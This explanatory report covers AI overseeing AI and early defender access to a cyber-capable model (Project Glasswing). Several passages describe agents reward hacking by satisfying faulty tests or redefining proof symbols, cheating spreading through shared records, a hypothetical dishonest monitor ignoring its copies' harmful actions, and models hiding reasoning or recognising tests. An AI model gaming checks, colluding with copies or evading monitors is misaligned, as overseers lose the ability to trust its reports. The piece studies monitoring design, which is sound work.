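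The method worked less well on a real product. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been chance. The agents had also worked with very small models and looked for shortcuts. On maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was usually right, which let them ignore the weak teacher. On coding problems, they grouped solutions by the model that wrote them and learned which groups tended to be correct.

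When the researchers let all nine agents choose their own approach, most of them settled on the same few ideas. Giving each a different starting point produced better results. Nine copies of a model are therefore much less independent of one another than nine separate researchers would be, and this is probably also true when the copies act as monitors.

In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and each idea got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. A separate evaluator scored the results and rejected any method that made the model noticeably worse at other tasks.

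The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't known about and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly worked in conversations run by Petri, too. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the humans, according to Anthropic's summary.

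Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as fair, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use and a human researcher $150, so a safety team could afford to have agents try many ideas it would otherwise never try. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to the final scores, which weakens the case for close human guidance on problems like these.

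AI has also become very good at attacking safeguards. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it had compared with bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

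In all three projects, someone could check the result without trusting the AI that produced it, by seeing whether a jailbreak worked or a score on a hidden test improved. Overseers have the most to gain from a stronger model on this kind of work, though it doesn't always have to be the newest one. By the time the April study appeared, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.6, for weeks.

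### The case against the newest model

Overseers who rely on a new model from its first day are trusting a system they haven't finished testing. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), by two members of Apollo Research, notes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents inside the labs. It calls for outside evaluators to test a monitor's capability and trustworthiness separately. A monitor could be able to recognise sabotage and still fail to report it.

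A monitor that is a copy of the model it watches has had the same training. If that training accidentally rewarded hiding failed experiments, the copy may classify a hidden failure as normal, however capable it is. An older model might have the same fault if its developers used the same data, but it has at least been in use for months, so someone could have noticed.

Models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of how much two models' errors overlap beyond chance. If two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, they should both miss about one of the same questions by chance. If they both miss six of the same questions, they probably share a blind spot, and one is less useful for checking the other than you would expect from their 90% scores.

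The study found that the overlap in models' errors tends to grow as they become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models whose errors resemble their own. One of the judges, a version of Google's Gemma 2, graded roughly 8,700 answers from each of dozens of models. A judge may therefore be lenient toward a wrong answer because it would have given the same one, without any intention to protect another model.

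In another part of the study, a strong model learned more from a weak teacher when their knowledge differed. Overseers could therefore choose a checker with knowledge the overseen model lacks, even if the checker is weaker overall. The models in the study are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but developers still train on much of the same public text.

### When a strict reviewer isn't enough

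An AI reviewer can fail in ways other than leniency. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to test how cheating spreads in teams. The agents wrote programs that had to pass several tests, one of which was faulty. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit a correct program that failed it. Writing code just to satisfy the faulty test was against the rules.

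Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. A more capable reviewer would hardly have helped, since it could have rejected only one more cheat. Removing rejected code from the record would probably help more, because other agents would no longer have an example to copy.

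Warnings from honest agents helped too. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and a second to 2. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the same cheat carried no label.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar problem that appeared in September among 100 Google DeepMind agents trying to prove mathematical theorems. One agent discovered that it could turn an unproven conjecture into something trivially true by changing what its symbols meant, without altering its text. The automatic checker accepted the result, and the platform added it to a shared library, where other agents found it. Soon the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. A capable model reading those proofs might well have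 noticed the trick, so this case supports using stronger reviewers, provided that they read the work before it reaches the library.

Vaid's results also give reason to doubt that an older model is the safer choice. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, an old model, and from 17% to 58% for the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Neither a model's age nor its maker seems a reliable guide, so overseers have to test each candidate in the setting where they plan to use it.

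These agents were mostly doing the work, not overseeing it, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But monitors that read one another's verdicts may be open to similar influence, so having each one reach its conclusion before seeing the others' would be a sensible precaution.

### Reading what a model doesn't write down

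A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't judge reasoning the model doesn't write down. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team expects this to become a bigger limitation. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), he reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

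If this continues, using a stronger model on the same transcripts may bring smaller and smaller gains. Lindsey's team has therefore shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work to safety research that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of that work is monitoring models' internal activity directly. Tools that translate this activity into text already underlie some of Anthropic's production monitors, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

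So a lab can use such a monitor to decide which sessions a person should look at first. It shouldn't give an agent access to its most sensitive systems just because the monitor raised no alarm. The tools also help after something has gone wrong, when investigators want to know what a model was responding to and have other evidence to compare with the translation.

Simpler monitors look for one signal. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes small detectors that its researchers built to catch the signal while a model works. These detectors don't need a powerful model to interpret a transcript, so they are inexpensive to run and raise less concern about a lenient judge. They do need access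 to the overseen model's internals, and someone has to check that the signal still indicates reward hacking in the next model.

### Newest, older or mixed

An overseer choosing a model for a job can start by asking what would happen if the model were wrong or dishonest. The newest model is a good choice for finding security holes, inventing attacks on a safeguard or suggesting fixes for a known fault, because people can test its output.

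A stronger model is a much worse choice when the overseer needs assurance that nothing is wrong. If it classifies 10,000 agent sessions as harmless, nobody will reread them all to check. An older model with a long record is more attractive for this, as long as it can follow what the agents are doing. The lab can test this by inserting sessions with known misbehaviour and counting how many the older model flags. If it misses too many, it is of little use for this task, even if it is trustworthy.

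A mix of models avoids depending on any one of them, but the benefit depends on how the overseer combines their answers. Suppose that agents take 100 harmful actions and 10,000 harmless ones. The newest model detects 90% of the harmful actions and an older one 80%, each flags 1% of the harmless ones by mistake, and their errors are independent:

| What triggers an alarm | Harmful actions missed | False alarms |
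|---|---|---|
| The newest model alone | 10 | 100 |
| The older model alone | 20 | 100 |
| Either model | 2 | 199 |
| Only both together | 28 | 1 |

Raising an alarm when either model objects misses the fewest harmful actions but causes nearly twice as many false alarms. The benefit is smaller if the models tend to miss the same actions. If the older model also missed half of the ten harmful actions that the newest missed, five would get through instead of two. If it missed all ten, it would add only false alarms.

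Using both models as monitors helps more if the newest one is dishonest. If it deliberately ignored every harmful action by copies of itself, a lab that relied on it alone would miss all 100. Adding the older model would reduce that to 20. This assumes the older model is honest and the newest can't influence it, for example by leaving a reassuring note in the log.

Using models from different developers should reduce the overlap further, because they don't share the same final training or company's mistakes. This is harder to arrange, because a lab won't want to send its internal logs to a rival's computers. The lab could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, but those models are some months behind the best, so it would have to test whether they could follow the newest agents' work.

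It probably makes sense for most labs to use the newest model to search for faults and to have an older model, along with at least one from another developer, monitor the agents. Overseers would then have less need to work with the newest model on its first day, but just as much need to study it. They have to measure whether the older monitors can still understand it and catch its misbehavior, and they need its weights to build tools that read its internal activity. An outside evaluator would also need access to the monitors, because testing the agents alone wouldn't show whether anyone would notice them misbehaving.

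## What early access did for cyber defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic gave an unreleased model to about 50 organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. This is the largest real trial so far of giving protectors a head start. Its results are easier to judge than those of most oversight work, because an engineer can reproduce a reported flaw, fix it and test the fix.

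### Differential access

The trial used an idea that predates the model, differential access, which means deliberately giving defenders a capability earlier or more fully than likely attackers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, worked out how to do this in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). It criticized developers for deciding who could use a model's hacking abilities mainly by thinking about misuse, without checking whether important defenders could use them safely. If developers refuse everyone, attackers may still steal a strong model, build their own or download a free one that is nearly as good. Defenders with nothing similar then become easier targets, which the paper calls an "offensive overhang".

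The paper describes three approaches, which a developer can also mix:

| Approach | When it fits | Who gets the capability | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities | Anyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | Medium-risk abilities | Vetted defenders, in tiers | Slow and complicated to run |
| Deny by default | The highest-risk abilities, such as those that would give a small criminal group the skills of a state | A select few | Most defenders go without |

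To choose among them, a developer first scores the model's hacking ability on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), based on one from Britain's AI Security Institute. The model's overall score is its highest in any area, so a model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another is a 5. The developer then sets a goal, such as fixing widely used open-source software, and looks for defenders who could help reach it. It rates them on how badly an attack on them would hurt everyone else, and on how well they could use and protect the model. It then chooses an approach and works out the policies, identity checks and monitoring.

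A defender's two ratings can conflict. A water company is essential but may have nobody who can run a powerful model or keep the login safe. The paper recommends favouring the firms that supply such companies with software and security services, since one repair then protects many customers. Under its most restrictive scheme, the model's owner, perhaps a government, would keep sole control of the model and run simulated attacks on behalf of other organisations.

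### Project Glasswing

Anthropic at first restricted access fairly tightly. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company launched the programme of that name on 7 April with eleven partners. They were Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, Claude Mythos Preview. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks by the launch.

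Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

The model soon found flaws that people had missed for years. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The programs' maintainers have fixed both.

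On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries would join the project once each had met Anthropic's security requirements. This second group included many more providers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware than the first, which had few. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could cause a catastrophe, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

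Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It couldn't vet that many individually or give them all an unrestricted model. Its partial solution, announced in August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), was to share the model's output instead of the model. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and list flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't instruct it to do anything else. A person has to approve every fix. This suits the water company in the earlier example much better than direct access would.

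On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its existing scheme for security professionals with a larger one in three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them as follows:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
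| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test an organisation's defences | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

All three tiers include the Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. Members of Project Glasswing moved to Specialized Access without reapplying for current models. Anthropic and the US government jointly review all other applicants for that tier. In six months, the company had gone from close to "deny by default" to a fairly typical case of "manage access".

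### Flaws found, confirmed and patched

Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that by 22 May Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. A tenfold difference is hard to explain by effort alone, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

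A flaw that someone has found still endangers users until someone else has confirmed it, written a fix and got the fix onto people's machines. Anthropic didn't give a total for how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws had reached that point. It did publish more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported and rated them | 6,202 |
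| Security researchers had checked them | 1,752 |
| They turned out to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| They were real and as serious as the model thought | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

Of the model's reports that people checked, about 91% described real flaws and 62% described serious ones. If the unchecked reports were equally accurate, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. But maintainers had fixed only 14% of the flaws they had heard about, and about 1% of everything the model had reported.

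The patch count was early and probably too low. Maintainers conventionally have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and Anthropic was only partway through that period. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing the fix. Anthropic included in the 530 some reports that maintainers had asked for before anyone had checked them, so the stages don't fit together perfectly.

Even so, Anthropic concluded that security was now held back by the work of checking, reporting and fixing flaws, rather than finding them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Several told Anthropic they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. These accounts come only through Anthropic, but it has little reason to invent complaints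 about its own project.

Companies that fix their own code have an easier time. Business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Anthropic didn't report how serious those flaws were, so the number isn't directly comparable with the 75. But it suggests that a less capable model used by people who can change the code may get more flaws fixed than a stronger one whose reports go to an overworked volunteer.

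In August, Anthropic added to its funding for repairs by announcing $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects patch flaws, automate the work or rule out whole classes of attack. The credits can pay for a model to draft a fix, but not for a maintainer's time to check it.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had launched its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations getting Mythos Preview.

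OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide which defenders got access. OpenAI didn't think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to use objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate more of the checks over time. An independent researcher with no connections could then qualify, whereas Anthropic at first chose which organisations could join Glasswing.

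OpenAI restricted access more tightly for GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work and can analyse software without the source code. It began with a limited group of vetted companies, organisations and researchers. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a version of a model already on sale, so letting thousands of people into the programme probably carried less risk than giving the same number access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI later added its newer GPT-5.5 and a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the programme.

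By October, the two programmes looked much more alike. Anthropic now accepts individuals for its lowest tier, and both companies ask for more proof before they remove more safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) also noted a commercial reason for selective access. It lets the companies keep their models' most dangerous abilities away from criminals and still sell them, at a time when both were considering going public.

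OpenAI's scanning product Codex Security, which didn't depend on an exclusive model, had also contributed to fixes for over 3,000 high-severity or critical flaws by mid-April. As with Claude Security, this shows how much defenders could do without the most capable model, but not whether they could have found the hardest flaws.

### Whether the head start protected anyone

Preventing an attack leaves little evidence, since nobody knows which flaws criminals would have found. Anthropic reported one clear success, at a partner bank where Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. But the model detected a fraud in progress, which is different from fixing software before anyone attacks it. A better test would be whether attackers later try to use flaws that Glasswing's partners had already fixed.

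The head start could help only if defenders finished their repairs before attackers got a similar model. Attackers would most likely get one as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Its maker can't withdraw it or monitor how people use it, and users can often remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the delay before open-weight models catch up as time for defenders to prepare.

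In July, the institute put that delay at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a top model from less than seven months earlier. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that the delay was six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3. Its maker, Z.ai, had held back the weights for a while to finish its safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

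If an open-weight model took six or seven months to match Mythos Preview, the head start that Anthropic announced on 7 April would have ended between early October and early November, but neither estimate proves that it did. AISI had found Mythos Preview to be an unusually large jump in ability and cautioned that its figures couldn't predict how soon open-weight models would make the same jump.

Suppose a volunteer project learns of 40 serious flaws on the first day, and its maintainers can work on two at a time. If each flaw takes two weeks to fix, they will have fixed 28 after six and a half months. Four more weeks of head start would let them fix four more. If they could work on three at a time, they would fix all 40 without any extra time. A project in this position would benefit more from another programmer than from earlier access.

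The head start may also have been less exclusive than Anthropic intended. The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reports that unauthorised users got into Mythos through private channels soon after the launch. Anthropic wasn't alone at the frontier either, since AISI saw a similar jump that month in OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that progress in open-weight models has made the fight over access to Mythos pointless. This seems right about any plan to keep such abilities from attackers permanently. It's less convincing against a programme whose stated aim was to give defenders a few months' head start, because Firefox's 271 repairs still protect its users after attackers get the same abilities.

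### The cost of patching in a hurry

Publishing a fix can create a danger, because attackers can study it while users wait for the update. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could exploit Firefox flaws in this interval. Defenders therefore have a reason to install fixes as soon as possible, and AI had just greatly increased the number of fixes they needed to install.

In mid-November, a series of outages hit government agencies, banks and communications companies. One took down the NSA's network. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed that outage to the patching of flaws in PHP, a programming language used on many websites. *AI May Be Breaking Everything Because It's Finding Too Many Things* (Gil, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that the NSA and Wall Street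 executives had told members of Congress the outages came from efforts to fix flaws AI had discovered. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle.

Officials were more careful in public. Starks (2026) notes in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* that administration witnesses at a hearing on 18 November blamed the outages on patching but didn't specify that AI had found the flaws. Clayton also testified that the outages were unrelated to one another. The witnesses saw no evidence that cyberattacks had caused the outages or that attackers were exploiting the time patching takes.

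Nobody has traced the outages to Project Glasswing in particular, and by November many defenders had other capable models. The outages still show that a sudden burst of discoveries can do damage even when all of them are genuine. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, accepted that faster patching might cause more outages but called it "vital" for security. He is probably right that a few outages are better than leaving serious flaws open. An organisation can limit the damage by fixing the most dangerous flaws first and testing each patch on a few machines, but both take staff time.

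Some regulators had expected this. In April, Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned that giving banks immediate, broad access to Mythos would itself be a systemic risk, because its findings could overwhelm their security teams. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, told S&P Global that existing ways of disclosing and patching flaws could become "structurally inadequate".

### Who was left out

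The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect everything from banks to power plants, had the most obvious claim to Mythos Preview of any US agency. But in April it had no access, while the NSA was using the model and the Commerce Department's AI testers were reportedly examining it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had at least briefed CISA on what the model could do.

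CISA got full access in June, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). By then, the White House hadn't told it clearly how to use the model. CISA had also lost more than a third of its workforce, so it might have struggled to act on thousands of findings even if it had received them in April.

Defenders outside the United States waited longer. The 40 or so companies to which Anthropic first offered access were all American, according to an Agence France-Presse report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. In late April, Germany's central bank called on the EU to demand access, arguing that European banks couldn't otherwise test themselves against an attacker who had the model. When euro area finance ministers discussed this on 4 May, none of their governments had access, though Britain's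 AI Security Institute had been able to test the model.

Anthropic wasn't solely responsible for this. It wanted to add about 70 organisations in the spring, but the White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic responded that computing power was "not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

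At the start of June, Anthropic decided to let ENISA join Glasswing (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, the US order that suspended Mythos 5 cut ENISA off, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept Mythos Preview (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). With open-weight models six or seven months behind, that delay used up about half the time ENISA might have had before they caught up.

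Organisations outside the programme could still get some protection from it. A French hospital that uses Firefox benefits from Mozilla's fixes even if it has no access to Mythos. But Mozilla won't find the flaws in software that only the hospital uses, or in a national payment system whose code no partner has examined. European regulators had good reason to worry most about systems like these.

### Who should choose

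Critics describe this as a governance gap. A private company was deciding which businesses and governments could prepare for a new kind of attack. It hadn't agreed its criteria with anyone outside, it answered to no voters, and those it left out had nobody else to appeal to. Security companies and operators of critical infrastructure spent two months lobbying it for access. An American company might also give priority to the firms whose software its customers use, while a small country may care most about its own cybersecurity agency.

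The best reply is that an international body to allocate access could have taken longer to set up than Anthropic's head start would last. In April, the company had a model that it considered too dangerous to release, and it expected rivals to catch up before long. It also suggested in its launch announcement that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually take over this kind of work.

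More government control wouldn't necessarily have helped those left out, either. The US government resisted the spring expansion, and its June order removed the one EU agency that was about to benefit. Governments answer to their own voters, who have little reason to care whether a bank in Frankfurt can test its systems.

That reply has become weaker with time. Anthropic had six months between the launch and the October tiers, yet it still decides who gets access, with the US government helping to review applications for the top tier. It has at least published reasons it might refuse someone. It considers whether it can confirm an applicant's identity, whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access, and whether the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but broad enough to justify many different decisions. Rejected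 applicants can reapply after a week, but only to Anthropic.

A company that can get the results of a Mythos scan of its code loses less if it can't use Mythos directly. An appeal to an outside body would still be useful for the top tier, where a refusal could leave a power grid without the tests it needs.

### What carries over to overseeing AI models

Glasswing's partners used Mythos as a tool and mostly didn't have to judge the model itself. When it proposed a repair, they could test the repaired program, so the model's honesty didn't matter. People who oversee AI models, however, often want to know whether a model is honest.

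Suppose testers discover that a new model hides failed experiments. Its developers train it to stop, and it then passes the test. It may have become more honest or only learned to recognise the test. An engineer who patches a browser rarely faces this problem, because ordinary software doesn't detect tests and behave better during them.

Software repairs also accumulate. A patched flaw usually stays patched, though later changes to the program may introduce others, so a few months of early work can protect users for years. An overseer's findings go out of date much faster, because the next model comes from a new round of training. That training may bring back a behavior that developers had removed, so somebody has to test for it again.

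Overseers also face a different opponent. Glasswing tried to give defenders a head start on outsiders who didn't have Mythos. If overseers are worried about the model itself, a lab can give them access before its developers, but it can't give them a head start on the model, which is present from the first day.

The comparison works best for a lab's own security. A team looking for holes in a sandbox or weaknesses in the systems that protect a model's weights is doing the same work as Glasswing's partners. It can test every fix, and because its company owns the code, it doesn't have to wait for a volunteer. For this work, the results from Mozilla and others are good evidence that a better model finds more weaknesses.

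Other overseers are more likely to repeat the open-source maintainers' experience. An evaluator with a powerful new model might send a lab 500 suspected problems in a week. Someone at the lab would then have to reproduce them, decide which are serious and persuade colleagues to change the model or delay its release. If the lab gives its overseers early access but doesn't add people to do this work, it will probably learn of more problems without fixing many more of them.
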